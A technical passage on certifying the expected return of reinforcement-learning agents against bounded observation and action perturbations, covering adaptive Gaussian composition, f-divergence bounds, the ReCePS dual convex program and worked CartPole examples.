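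The first replacement removes the attacker's own randomness. The attacker wants to make some fixed event unlikely. Whenever it would choose a perturbation at random, at least one of the possible choices makes that event no more likely than the random mixture does, so the attacker can always pick that choice instead.

Next, the proof enlarges the last perturbation until the total is exactly $B$. This can only lower the worst-case probability, and the lengths of the other perturbations then determine the length of the last one.

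The main step merges perturbations. Write $\eta_t=o_t-s_t$ for the gap between the noisy and the true reading. The likelihood ratio of the episode is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\big(\eta_t\cdot\delta_t-\tfrac12\|\delta_t\|_2^2\big)\Big),$$

so the worst event consists of the episodes in which this sum stays below some threshold. Take the last two perturbations, at steps $j$ and $j+1$, and fix everything that happened before the noise draw at step $j$. Suppose that the later perturbation already points along the first coordinate. Its length is also settled, because it has to use up exactly what remains of the budget. The worst event is then a half-space in the remaining noise variables, with a flat boundary. The probability that a round Gaussian gives to a half-space depends only on the distance from its centre to the boundary, and not on the direction.

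We can therefore replace the two perturbations with a single one at step $j$, along the first coordinate, of length $\sqrt{\|\delta_j\|_2^2+\|\delta_{j+1}\|_2^2}$. For example, perturbations of length $0.6\sigma$ and $0.8\sigma$ become a single perturbation of length $\sigma$. The boundary moves, but its distances from the clean and attacked centres stay the same, and so do both probabilities. Repeating this from the last step back to the first leaves an attacker who uses the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first reading.

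For that attacker, the worst event is that the first coordinate of $\eta_1$ stays below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A shift of $B$ lowers the probability of this event from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$. With $p=0.9$ and $B=0.5\sigma$, it falls to 0.78, as in the earlier example of a single push.

The first-coordinate attacker gives the worst case over all possible environments and policies, including a game in which the first observation alone determines the outcome. The lemma therefore does not imply that a real attacker should use its whole perturbation budget at once. Against a CartPole agent, an attacker would probably do better to wait until the pole is leaning.

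### From events to every f-divergence

The guarantee for events also limits the divergences. Applying it to the complement of an event shows that an event with clean probability $p$ has attacked probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+B/\sigma)$. The hockey-stick divergence with factor $\gamma$ is therefore at most the maximum of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+B/\sigma)-\gamma p$ over all $p$. Shifting a single reading by $B$ attains this maximum. For $\gamma=1$ and $B=\sigma$, it gives a total variation limit of 0.383.

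Other f-divergences follow because we can build any convex function out of hockey-stick functions, their mirror images and a straight line. For a smooth $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$f(u)=f'(1)(u-1)+\int_1^\infty f''(\gamma)\max(u-\gamma,0)\,d\gamma+\int_0^1 f''(\gamma)\max(\gamma-u,0)\,d\gamma .$$

Setting $u=q/p$ and averaging under $p$ makes the linear term vanish, because the likelihood ratio has mean 1. The first integral becomes a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences, and the second becomes the same kind of sum with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The weights $f''$ are never negative, so if no hockey-stick divergence exceeds its one-reading value in either direction, the f-divergence doesn't exceed its own one-reading value either. For the coins with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 and KL divergence, where $f''(\gamma)=1/\gamma$, the two integrals are 0.130 and 0.024, which add up to the 0.154 calculated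 earlier.

Smith and Thakurta (2022) reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They show how to generate the whole sequence of noisy answers from one noisy number, without knowing the later questions in advance. By the data-processing inequality, the sequence then has no larger f-divergence than the single number.

Consider two readings, with everything measured in units of σ and $B=1$. We start from one number $W_0$, which is a standard normal draw if there is no attack and the same draw plus 1 if there is. Suppose the attacker's first perturbation is 0.6. We draw independent noise $U_1$ with variance 0.64 and output $W_1=0.6W_0+U_1$. This has variance 1 and a mean of 0 or 0.6, exactly like the first noisy reading. If the attacker sees $W_1$ and then chooses a second perturbation of 0.8, we output $W_2=0.8W_0-0.75U_1$.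 This has variance 1 and a mean of 0 or 0.8, and its noise is independent of the noise in $W_1$. We don't use the value 0.8 until after we output $W_1$, so the attacker can choose it after seeing $W_1$. A smaller second perturbation would also work, with some fresh noise added. Smith and Thakurta show that the method extends to any number of steps, as long as the squared perturbations sum to at most $B^2$.

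### Which noises allow the reduction?

In ReCePS, Mu and colleagues place the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first perturbation, which they describe as a way to simplify the analysis. If this were only an assumption about the attacker, the certificate would cover only attackers who strike once, at the start, and would be of little use. Kumar and colleagues' lemma justifies the reduction to this case when the noise is Gaussian with equal width in every direction and the budget is ℓ2. As with a single reading, the same bound then covers an ℓ1 budget of the same size.

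The merging step needs rotationally symmetric noise, so it fails for Laplace and uniform noise, but some bounds still hold. With uniform noise on the interval from $-w$ to $w$, the total variation at one step is at most $\|\delta_t\|_1/(2w)$. Adding these up over the episode gives $B/(2w)$, the same bound as for a single reading, whereas simple addition does not give the single-reading bound for Gaussian noise.

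For Laplace noise of scale $b$, shifting one coordinate by $x$ gives a KL divergence of $x/b+e^{-x/b}-1$. This function is convex and starts at zero, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget gains nothing by splitting it across readings. At $B=0.5\sigma$, a single perturbation gives a KL divergence of 0.200, while two equal halves give a total of 0.112. The Rényi divergences of order above 1 are also convex and start at zero. The bounds computed for an attack on a single reading are therefore unchanged against an adaptive ℓ1 attacker.

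Hockey-stick divergences under Laplace noise are harder to handle. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that track the full trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms when someone tries to tell $q$ from $p$. This curve contains the same information as all the hockey-stick divergences together. Curves for Gaussian noise never cross, so of any two ways of continuing, one is at least as revealing as the other at every rate of false alarms. Laplace curves can cross, so an adversary who sees the first noise draw can use it to choose between two continuations, and $q$ can then be easier to tell from $p$ than if either continuation had been fixed in advance.

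Their worked counterexample uses Gaussian noise in a process that ignores any given record half the time. One continuation has two steps with shifts of 2 standard deviations each, and the other has two steps with shifts of 0.1 and 10. Both pass a filter that checks each continuation separately, but an analyst who chooses between them after the first answer exceeds the budget.

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, independently proved that exact accounting is safe for every possible budget only if all the curves, including those for combined steps, can be ranked from least to most revealing. They also showed that when the usual filter with an (ε, δ) budget fails, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm) in the number of adaptive rounds and in 1/ε and 1/δ.

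Because of these theorems, we can't assume that the one-reading hockey-stick value is correct for Laplace noise with a fixed ℓ1 budget. They don't prove it wrong, though, because they concern analysts who can choose among many mechanisms under any budget. Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences for tight certificates and Rényi divergences for combining many independent parts. Against an adaptive attacker, only Gaussian noise clearly offers both advantages.

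### When the defender adapts as well

The Gaussian result also lets the defender adapt. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies an image classifier that takes several noisy copies of the same image and uses each one to decide how to make the next. In the main design, the classifier uses the first copy to produce a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the image, so the second copy needs less noise. If the copies have noise levels $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, the certificate equals that of a single copy with noise $\sigma$, where $1/\sigma^2=\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2$. Two copies with noise of 0.71 therefore give the same certificate as one with noise of 0.5, and adapting the second to the first does not weaken it. The method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 1.6 percentage points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*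 (2025) combines the same rule with a privacy filter to certify a classifier that first cleans up the image over many noisy steps.

A reinforcement-learning agent could vary its noise in the same way, for instance by adding less when the pole is close to falling. Each step then contributes $\|\delta_t\|_2^2/\sigma_t^2$ instead of $\|\delta_t\|_2^2/\sigma^2$. This helps little against an episode budget, because the attacker can use the whole budget at the step with the least noise. Against a per-step limit $c$, the agent could keep a running total of $c^2/\sigma_t^2$ and raise the noise as needed to keep that total below a fixed maximum. The agent must choose the noise level from the noisy readings, because a choice based on the raw reading would expose the perturbation without any noise to mask it. Lyu and colleagues reject an earlier defence for classifiers that tuned the noise to each test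 image, because its analysis did not account for that tuning.

### Longer episodes need more noise

If the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, the bound is the same for 10 steps as for 10,000. If each step is limited instead, the equivalent episode budget grows with the square root of the number of steps. The table assumes that each perturbation can have length up to $0.1\sigma$. Its last column gives the certified probability of an event that has probability 0.9 without an attack.

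| Steps | Equivalent $B$ | KL | Total variation | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.5\sigma$ | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.78 |
| 100 | $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.61 |
| 200 | $1.41\sigma$ | 1 | 0.520 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | $3.16\sigma$ | 5 | 0.886 | 0.03 |

Keeping the certified probability at 0.61 over 1,000 steps would take noise 3.16 times as large, which most agents could not tolerate.

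Kumar and colleagues' certificate was useful for a one-round game of Pong lasting about 100 steps, but failed for the full game, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. They attribute the failure to the bound having to cover a worst-case environment, where any perturbation can damage all later rewards. In Pong, only the positions of the paddles and the momentum of the ball carry over between rounds, so a mistake in one round barely affects the next. To lower the average result, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent's tolerance for noise does not grow.

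In some tasks the chain rule gives a tighter bound, because it counts only the steps that attacked episodes reach. In CartPole, a successful attack ends the episode early, which leaves the attacker fewer steps to perturb. Let $L$ be the average return under attack, which is also the average number of steps. With perturbations of $0.1\sigma$, the KL divergence is at most $0.005L$, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most $0.05\sqrt L$. If the agent averages 190 without an attack and returns range from 0 to 200, then $L\ge190-10\sqrt L$, so $L$ is at least 93. Using the table's total variation for the full 200 steps gives a lower bound of only 86.

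### Attackers who change actions

Some attackers leave the readings alone and replace up to $k$ of the agent's actions. Noise in the observations gives no protection here, so Mu and colleagues randomise the actions instead. At each step, their smoothed policy takes its preferred action with probability $1-e$, and otherwise picks one of the other $N-1$ actions at random. If the attacker replaces the preferred action before this random choice, the replacement gets probability $1-e$ and the original drops to $e/(N-1)$. Each change therefore produces the KL divergence

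$$\Big(1-e-\frac{e}{N-1}\Big)\log\frac{(1-e)(N-1)}{e}.$$

With two actions, as in CartPole, one change is like swapping a coin that lands heads with probability $1-e$ for one that lands heads with probability $e$. Steps that the attacker leaves alone add nothing to the divergence. However the attacker times the changes, we can decide their outcomes with $k$ independent coin flips prepared in advance, one per change. Every f-divergence is therefore at most its value for $k$ independent flips. Mu and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which is exactly $k$ times as large for $k$ independent flips as for one. At order 2, the divergence for one change is 2.09 when $e=0.1$ and 0.57 when $e=0.3$.

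| Chance of a swap, $e$ | KL, one change | Total variation, one change | KL, three changes | Total variation, three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.8 | 5.27 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

These bounds require an agent that often acts wrongly: with $e=0.3$, it makes the wrong push in about 60 of 200 steps. The bounds weaken when there are more actions, because the random choices spread over more alternatives. With four actions and $e=0.3$, one change adds 1.17 to the divergence.

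How the policy is randomised also matters. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the agent takes its worst action with a fixed probability. With two actions, this is the same as picking another action at random. With three or more, the clean policy would never take some of the actions, and an attacker who got the agent to take one of them would make the KL divergence infinite.

The randomisation must also come after the attacker's change. If the attacker can overwrite the command that reaches the motor, the wrong push happens with certainty, and the KL divergence of one such step is 2.30 for $e=0.1$ and 1.20 for $e=0.3$. The value for $e=0.3$ is more than three times the one in the table. An attacker who sees the random choice first can do even more damage, because they can save their changes for the steps where the agent was about to act correctly. A robot would therefore need to make its random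 choice after the last point where tampering is possible, in a component the attacker cannot reach.

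## How does a convex program turn a divergence bound into a certified return?

Once we know that every attacked distribution q lies within a divergence ρ of the clean distribution p, we can certify the lowest expected return of any distribution that close to p:

$$\min_q\ \mathbb E_q[J]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_f(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho .$$

The unknown in this problem is a probability distribution over episodes, but the problem has a second form, called the dual, in which we maximise over only two numbers. For the common divergences, we can solve most or all of the dual by hand.

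The example throughout is an imaginary CartPole agent. Without an attack, it keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in 90% of episodes and scores 0 in the other 10%, so its mean return is 180. For an attacker with $B=0.5\sigma$, the Gaussian formulas give a radius ρ of 0.197 for total variation, 0.125 for KL divergence and 0.284 for chi-square divergence.

### Replacing the attacker with a ball

The divergence ball contains every attack within the budget, so the minimum return over the ball is a valid lower bound. The bound still holds though the ball also includes distributions that no attacker could produce, such as one in which the pole falls although every push was correct. Mu and colleagues use the ball because the attacker's own set of distributions may not be convex, and nobody can optimise over it directly.

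A direct search for the worst perturbations would have to work through the policy network, and it could stop at a local minimum that isn't the worst case. With the ball, the network drops out. In terms of the likelihood ratio $z=q/p$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{z\ge0}\ \mathbb E_p[zJ]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_p[z]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_p[f(z)]\le\rho .$$

Each episode's return is now a fixed number, however complicated the network is, and we choose only how to reweight the episodes. The objective and the first constraint are linear in $z$. Since $f$ is convex, the average of two reweightings that satisfy the second constraint also satisfies it. The problem is therefore convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

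The certified return depends only on the distribution of returns. If a reweighting gives different weights to two episodes with the same return, we can give both their average weight. This leaves the expected return unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, doesn't increase the divergence. For the example agent, the only unknown is therefore the probability $x$ of scoring 200 under attack. We need the smallest $x$ for which the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $x$ and one that does so with probability 0.9 is at most ρ. Under total variation, $x=0.9-0.197=0.703$, which gives a certified return of 140.5.

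### Deriving the dual

An agent with many possible returns needs a separate weight for each, and the dual avoids this. We start by moving the two constraints into the objective, with a multiplier $\nu>0$ for the divergence limit and a multiplier $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the noise $\eta_t$ in the adaptive proof.) The result is the Lagrangian:

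$$L(z,\eta,\nu)=\mathbb E_p[zJ]+\nu\big(\mathbb E_p[f(z)]-\rho\big)+\eta\big(1-\mathbb E_p[z]\big).$$

For any $z$ that satisfies the constraints, the second term is zero or negative and the third is zero, so $L$ is at most $\mathbb E_p[zJ]$. If we minimise $L$ over every $z\ge0$, ignoring the constraints, we therefore get a lower bound on $\mathbb E_p[zJ]$ for every distribution in the ball.

Collecting the terms that contain $z$ gives

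$$L=\eta-\nu\rho+\mathbb E_p\big[\nu f(z)-(\eta-J)z\big].$$

Nothing links the weights of different episodes any more, so we can minimise inside the brackets one episode at a time. The convex conjugate of $f$ does this:

$$f^*(y)=\max_{z\ge0}\,\big(yz-f(z)\big).$$

It is the largest amount by which a straight line of slope $y$ through the origin rises above the graph of $f$. With $y=(\eta-J)/\nu$, the smallest value inside the brackets is $-\nu f^*(y)$. The best lower bound is therefore

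$$\max_{\eta,\ \nu>0}\ \ \eta-\nu\rho-\nu\,\mathbb E_p\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\eta-J}{\nu}\right)\right].$$

The average is over clean episodes, so nobody has to simulate an attack. In practice, we estimate it from sampled episodes and must correct for sampling error.

Every pair $(\eta,\nu)$ gives a valid bound, so an optimiser that stops early produces a weaker but still valid certificate. For some divergences, $f^*$ is infinite when its argument exceeds a threshold, and a pair that puts the argument above that threshold at any possible return gives a bound of minus infinity. We call the other pairs admissible. The objective is jointly concave in $\eta$ and $\nu$, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

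At the maximum, the dual variable $\nu$ is the rate at which the certified return falls as the divergence bound ρ grows. For the example agent under KL divergence, $\nu$ is about 161 at $B=0.5\sigma$, so raising ρ from 0.125 to 0.135 lowers the certified return by about 1.6 steps. The other dual variable, $\eta$, determines the threshold between low returns, which become more likely in the worst case, and high returns, which become less likely.

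The best dual bound equals the exact minimum over the ball whenever ρ is positive and the returns are bounded. This equality, called strong duality, follows from Slater's condition, which requires some distribution to have a divergence strictly below the limit. The clean distribution always does, because its divergence from itself is zero. If the ball includes a distribution that always gives the worst return, no pair attains the maximum, and the bound approaches it as $\nu$ shrinks to zero. Strong duality doesn't close the gap between the ball and the set of real attacks.

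### The same program in ReCePS

Theorem 1 of ReCePS has the program in a slightly different form. With ρ for the radius and $\eta'$ for their version of $\eta$, it is

$$\max_{\eta',\ \nu>0}\ \ \nu\left[\eta'-\mathbb E_p\!\left[f^*\!\left(\eta'+\rho-\frac{J}{\nu}\right)\right]\right].$$

Substituting $\eta=\nu(\eta'+\rho)$ turns this into the dual above. The result is the minimum return over the ball, and so a lower bound on the minimum return under attack, although the last line of the proof equates the two.

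Mu and colleagues build the proof on a duality formula from Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*. That work concerns the optimized certainty equivalent, a way to value an uncertain income that its authors first proposed in 1986. A person takes a fixed amount $\eta$ now and values whatever is left, $J-\eta$, with a utility function that penalises shortfalls. The certainty equivalent is the total value under the best choice of $\eta$. If the utility of a remainder $x$ is $-f^*(-x)$, duality gives

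$$\max_\eta\big\{\eta-\mathbb E_p[f^*(\eta-J)]\big\}=\min_q\big\{\mathbb E_q[J]+D_f(q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The right side describes an attacker who can choose any distribution but is penalised for its divergence from p. Dividing $J$ by $\nu$, multiplying the result by $\nu$ and subtracting $\nu\rho$ turns this penalty into a limit on the divergence and gives the certification program. ReCePS expands OCE as "Optimal Control of Expectations", which may confuse readers looking for the original theory.

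Mu and colleagues describe their program as jointly convex, but the form printed in Theorem 1 contains the product $\nu\eta'$, which is not jointly concave in $\nu$ and $\eta'$. For total variation and hockey-stick divergence, they replace the product with a single variable, which makes the objectives concave. They keep the product in the Rényi objective and solve it with a general nonlinear optimiser, although the same substitution would make that objective concave too.

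### Total variation moves the best episodes to the bottom

We need only the conjugates below to write out the program for each divergence. For Rényi divergence, the table uses the related f-divergence $H_\alpha$.

| Divergence | $f^*(y)$ | Restriction on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\max(y,-\tfrac12)$ | $y\le\tfrac12$ |
| KL | $e^{y-1}$ | none |
| Chi-square | $\max(1+\tfrac y2,0)^2-1$ | none |
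| Hockey-stick, factor γ ≥ 1 | $\gamma\max(y,0)$ | $y\le1$ |
| $H_\alpha$, order α > 1 | $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}+\left(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\max(y,0)\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ | none |

For total variation, the restriction means that $\eta$ can be at most $J_{\min}+\nu/2$, where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest possible return. Setting $\eta$ to this limit and writing $t=J_{\min}+\nu$ leaves one variable:

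$$\max_{t}\ \ \mathbb E_p[\min(J,t)]-\rho\,(t-J_{\min}).$$

The best $t$ is the return that a fraction ρ of clean episodes exceed. In the worst case, the attack moves probability ρ from the episodes with the highest returns to the lowest possible return. For the example agent, $t=200$, and the certified return is $180-0.1974\times200=140.5$.

This bound is no better than subtracting the total variation times the range of returns from the mean, because more than 19.7% of the agent's episodes already have the maximum return. The program gives a better bound when fewer episodes reach the maximum. Suppose another agent scores 200 in 10% of episodes and 160 in the rest, for a mean of 164. The simpler calculation gives 124.5, while the program gives 128.4 because only 10% of episodes can lose 200 and the others affected by the attack can lose at most 160.

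### Hockey-stick divergence inflates the lower tail

A limit on hockey-stick divergence lets an attack make any episode up to γ times as likely at no cost. Only the probability beyond that factor counts toward ρ. The worst-case distribution therefore multiplies the probability of the lowest-scoring clean episodes by γ, continuing up the returns until it has assigned a total probability of $1-\rho$. It puts the remaining ρ on the lowest possible return. The certified return is

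$$\rho\,J_{\min}+(1-\rho)\times\text{the average return of the lowest fraction }\tfrac{1-\rho}{\gamma}\text{ of clean episodes}.$$

With γ = 2 and $B=0.5\sigma$, the radius is 0.026 and the fraction is 48.7%. The worst 48.7% of the example agent's clean episodes consist of all the failures, with probability 0.1, and successes with probability 0.387. Doubling these probabilities gives 0.2 and 0.774, and the remaining 0.026 goes to failure, so the certified return is $0.774\times200\approx154.8$.

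The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1 the divergence is total variation, and the formula gives 140.5 again. At γ = 10 it gives 0, because failures that make up 10% of clean episodes can then make up all the attacked episodes.

### KL divergence tilts the distribution exponentially

The conjugate of $f(z)=z\log z$ is the maximum of $yz-z\log z$ over $z$. The maximum is at $z=e^{y-1}$, and its value is also $e^{y-1}$. In the worst case, an episode's weight is therefore proportional to $e^{-J/\nu}$, so each additional step of return reduces the weight by the same percentage.

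For a fixed $\nu$, the best $\eta$ is the one that makes these weights average 1. Substituting it leaves a problem in one variable:

$$\max_{\nu>0}\ \ -\nu\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-J/\nu}\big]-\nu\rho .$$

At $B=0.5\sigma$, the maximum for the example agent is at $\nu\approx161$. The average of $e^{-J/\nu}$ is $0.1+0.9\,e^{-200/161}\approx0.360$, so the first term is about 164.5 and the second about 20.1. The certified return is 144.4. We can check it without the dual: the attacked probability of scoring 200 is $144.4/200=0.722$, and

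$$0.722\log\frac{0.722}{0.9}+0.278\log\frac{0.278}{0.1}\approx-0.159+0.284=0.125,$$

which is exactly the radius. Using $\nu=100$ instead of 161 would give 138.1, a valid bound that gives away about six steps.

The first term of the KL program is the exponential utility that Li and colleagues certify, with $\beta=-1/\nu$. Subtracting $\nu\rho$ from a clean agent's exponential utility therefore gives a lower bound on its mean return under attack. An agent with erratic returns has a low exponential utility, so its certified return is also low.

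### Chi-square divergence charges for variance

With chi-square divergence, the worst-case weight falls in a straight line as the return rises. If $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the clean return, the weight is

$$z=1-(J-\mu)\sqrt{\rho/v}.$$

As long as this is never negative, the certified return is exactly

$$\mu-\sqrt{\rho\,v}.$$

We can also prove this bound without duality. Since $z$ averages 1 under $p$, the drop in expected return is the average under $p$ of $(1-z)(J-\mu)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most $v\sqrt{\mathbb E_p[(z-1)^2]}$, and the square root is at most $\rho$.

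The example agent's return has a variance of $200^2\times0.9\times0.1=3{,}600$ and a standard deviation of 60. At $B=0.5\sigma$ the certified return is

$$180-60\times\sqrt{0.284}=180-32.0=148.0 .$$

The worst-case weights are 0.822 for successes and 2.60 for failures, which makes their attacked probabilities 0.740 and 0.260.

For large radii, the straight line goes below zero at the highest returns. The formula is still a valid lower bound, but it corresponds to negative probabilities and becomes too pessimistic. At $B=2\sigma$ it gives −259 for the example agent, whose return cannot be negative. The full dual program avoids this by setting the negative weights to zero and recalculating the rest, which is why its conjugate contains a maximum with zero.

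A steady agent gets a much better chi-square certificate than an erratic one with the same mean. An agent that scores 160 or 200 with equal probability also averages 180, but its standard deviation is only 20, and its chi-square certificate at $B=0.5\sigma$ is 169.3. Its total variation certificate is 172.1 if the defender knows that scores below 160 are impossible. If the defender can't rule out a score of 0, it drops to 140.5, the same as for the erratic agent.

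### Rényi divergence adds a choice of order

A limit $R$ on the Rényi divergence of order α is the same as a limit on $H_\alpha$ of

$$\rho=\frac{e^{(\alpha-1)R}-1}{\alpha-1}.$$

The chi-square formula requires converting $R$ to ρ first. At order 2 and $B=0.5\sigma$, $R$ is 0.25 and ρ is 0.284. Using 0.25 in the formula would certify a return of 150 instead of 148.0, and the extra two steps would be unproven.

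For orders above 1, the worst-case weight is proportional to $\max(\eta-J,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. At order 2 the weight falls linearly with $J$ until it reaches zero, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the exponential tilt of KL divergence. Trying several orders can improve the certificate. At $B=0.5\sigma$, order 3 certifies a return of 149.6 for the example agent, slightly more than chi-square, while order 10 certifies only 122.4. At $B=\sigma$ lower orders do better, and order 1.5 certifies 103.2.

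The program depends on the attack only through ρ, so it also covers attackers who replace actions. Suppose a CartPole agent swaps its push with probability 0.3 and has the same returns of 200 or 0. If the attacker replaces one action, the chi-square divergence is 0.762 and the certified return is 127.6, compared with 100 under total variation. If the attacker replaces three actions, chi-square gives the lower certified return, 53.2 compared with 66.4 under total variation.

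### The best divergence changes with the budget

The table gives the example agent's certified return at four observation budgets.

| Budget | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25\sigma$ | 160.1 | 163.5 | 164.8 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 140.5 | 144.4 | 148.0 |
| $\sigma$ | 103.4 | 101.0 | 101.4 |
| $2\sigma$ | 43.5 | 9.8 | 0 |

At $B=\sigma$ the radii are 0.383 for total variation, 0.5 for KL divergence and 1.718 for chi-square. Total variation, previously the worst of the three, now gives the best bound. It lowers the probability of scoring 200 to $0.9-0.383=0.517$, and the return to 103.4. Under KL divergence, that probability falls to 0.505, where the divergence reaches 0.5, and the return is 101.0. The chi-square formula gives $180-60\times\sqrt{1.718}=101.4$.

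When the budget is small, KL and chi-square both lower the certified return by about $B/\sigma$ times the standard deviation of the return, or 60 steps per unit of $B/\sigma$ here. Total variation is then roughly $0.4B/\sigma$, and each unit of it lowers the certified return by 200 steps, so its certificate falls by about 80 steps per unit of $B/\sigma$.

Which divergence gives the highest certified return depends on the agent. If an agent scores 200 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, its return has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, and total variation gives the highest certified return even at small budgets. At $B=0.5\sigma$, the certified return is 60.5 with total variation, 51.1 with KL and 46.7 with chi-square.

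Total variation works best at large budgets because its radius never exceeds 1, while the KL and chi-square radii grow without limit. For the original agent, the chi-square certificate reaches zero at $B=1.52\sigma$, the KL certificate at $2.15\sigma$ and the total variation certificate at $3.29\sigma$.

### Using several divergences at once

Every attack within the budget satisfies all the divergence limits together, so we can search only the distributions that lie in all the balls. Rose and Oprea restate the general dual from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. It has one multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each divergence limit $\rho_i$. In terms of returns, the program is

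$$\max_{\eta,\ \lambda_i\ge0}\ \ \eta-\sum_i\lambda_i\rho_i-\mathbb E_p\big[f_\lambda^*(\eta-J)\big],\qquad f_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i f_i .$$

With a single divergence, $\lambda_1$ is $\nu$ and we recover the earlier dual. Adding a divergence cannot lower the optimum, because the solver can set the new multiplier to zero. The conjugate of the combined function often has no simple formula, but we can compute it numerically by maximising over a single number for each return.

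For the agent that scores either 200 or 0, combining divergences gives the same certificate as the best single divergence. Each divergence bound sets a minimum probability of scoring 200, and the highest of these minimums determines the certified return. With three or more possible returns, combining divergences can certify a higher return than any single divergence does.

Suppose an agent scores 0 in 5% of clean episodes, 100 in 15% and 200 in 80%, for a mean of 175. At $B=\sigma$, the certified return is 98.4 with total variation, 107.3 with KL and 104.7 with chi-square. Using total variation and chi-square together gives 109.8.

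Combining the limits raises the certified return because the worst case under each one violates the other. Under total variation alone, the attack moves probability 0.383 from the score of 200 to the score of 0. That makes the score of 0 almost nine times as likely and raises the chi-square divergence to about 3.1, well over its limit of 1.718. Under chi-square alone, the attack removes probability 0.489 from the score of 200, which exceeds the total variation limit. A distribution within both limits has to leave more episodes at 100 or 200. The worst such distribution has a KL divergence of 0.469, so adding the KL limit of 0.5 changes nothing.

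### When we know only the probabilities of events

The full program needs the distribution of returns. A certificate for a classifier usually starts from less, such as a lower bound $\theta_a$ on the probability of the most likely label and an upper bound $\theta_b$ on the probability of the runner-up. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* calls this the information-limited setting. Certification then takes a convex program with just three unknowns, the attacked probabilities of the top label, the runner-up and everything else:

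$$\min_{\zeta\ge0}\ \zeta_a-\zeta_b\quad\text{subject to}\quad \zeta_a+\zeta_b+\zeta_c=1,\qquad D_{f_i}(\zeta\,\|\,\theta)\le\rho_i\ \text{ for each } i,$$

where $\theta=(\theta_a,\theta_b,1-\theta_a-\theta_b)$. By the data-processing inequality, sorting the noisy inputs into these three groups can't increase any divergence, so every attack satisfies the constraints. If the minimum is positive, the top label stays ahead.

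For clean probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total variation bound at $B=0.5\sigma$ lets an attack move at most 0.197 of probability from the top label to the runner-up, which leaves a lead of 0.105. The lead is 0.070 under chi-square and 0.067 under KL, so all three bounds certify the prediction because the lead stays positive.

KL divergence also gives a formula for the largest certifiable perturbation. The smallest KL divergence that makes the two leading labels equally likely is $-\log\big(1-(\sqrt{\theta_a}-\sqrt{\theta_b})^2\big)$, reached by tilting the distribution exponentially. The prediction is safe as long as $B^2/2\sigma^2$ is below this value. In the example, this certifies perturbations up to $0.574\sigma$, compared with $0.637\sigma$ for total variation and $0.570\sigma$ for chi-square. *CRFL* uses this framework to derive a closed-form KL certificate for its smoothed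 model parameters.

The same approach works for returns. Suppose we know only that at least 90% of clean episodes last 150 steps or more. The program then splits episodes into two groups, those that last this long and those that don't, and finds the lowest probability of the longer group under attack. At $B=0.5\sigma$ the three divergences give lower bounds of 0.703, 0.722 and 0.740. If we use the largest bound and count every shorter episode as 0, we certify an expected return of $0.740\times150=111$.

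With more thresholds, the program has one unknown for each band of returns and counts each episode as earning the lowest return in its band. This rounding keeps the bound valid but discards the differences between returns in the same band. If the agent in this example scored 200 whenever it passed 150, the full program would certify 148.0.

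## How is the program solved from sampled episodes without losing the guarantee?

The dual program contains an average over clean episodes, which Mu and colleagues estimate from two separate sets of episodes. They use the first set to choose the dual variables η and ν, and the second to calculate the resulting bound. Every admissible pair of η and ν gives a valid bound, so only sampling error in the second set can affect the guarantee.

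### The two rounds of Algorithm 1

The procedure, which ReCePS sets out as Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Run the smoothed policy for 1,000 episodes with no attacker, drawing new noise at every step, and record the returns.
2. Put the average over these returns into the dual program and solve it for η and ν.
3. Keep that pair fixed, run 10,000 new episodes, and calculate $h(J_i)=\nu f^*\big((\eta-J_i)/\nu\big)$ for each return $J_i$.
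4. Average these values, add a margin for sampling error, and subtract the result from $\eta-\nu\rho$.

With $n$ episodes in the second round and a permitted error probability of κ, the certified return is

$$\eta-\nu\rho-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(J_i)-R\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\kappa)}{2n}} .$$

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples can differ from the true mean when every sample lies in a known interval. $R$ is the length of that interval for $h$. With 10,000 episodes and κ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0152, so the margin is about 1.5% of $R$.

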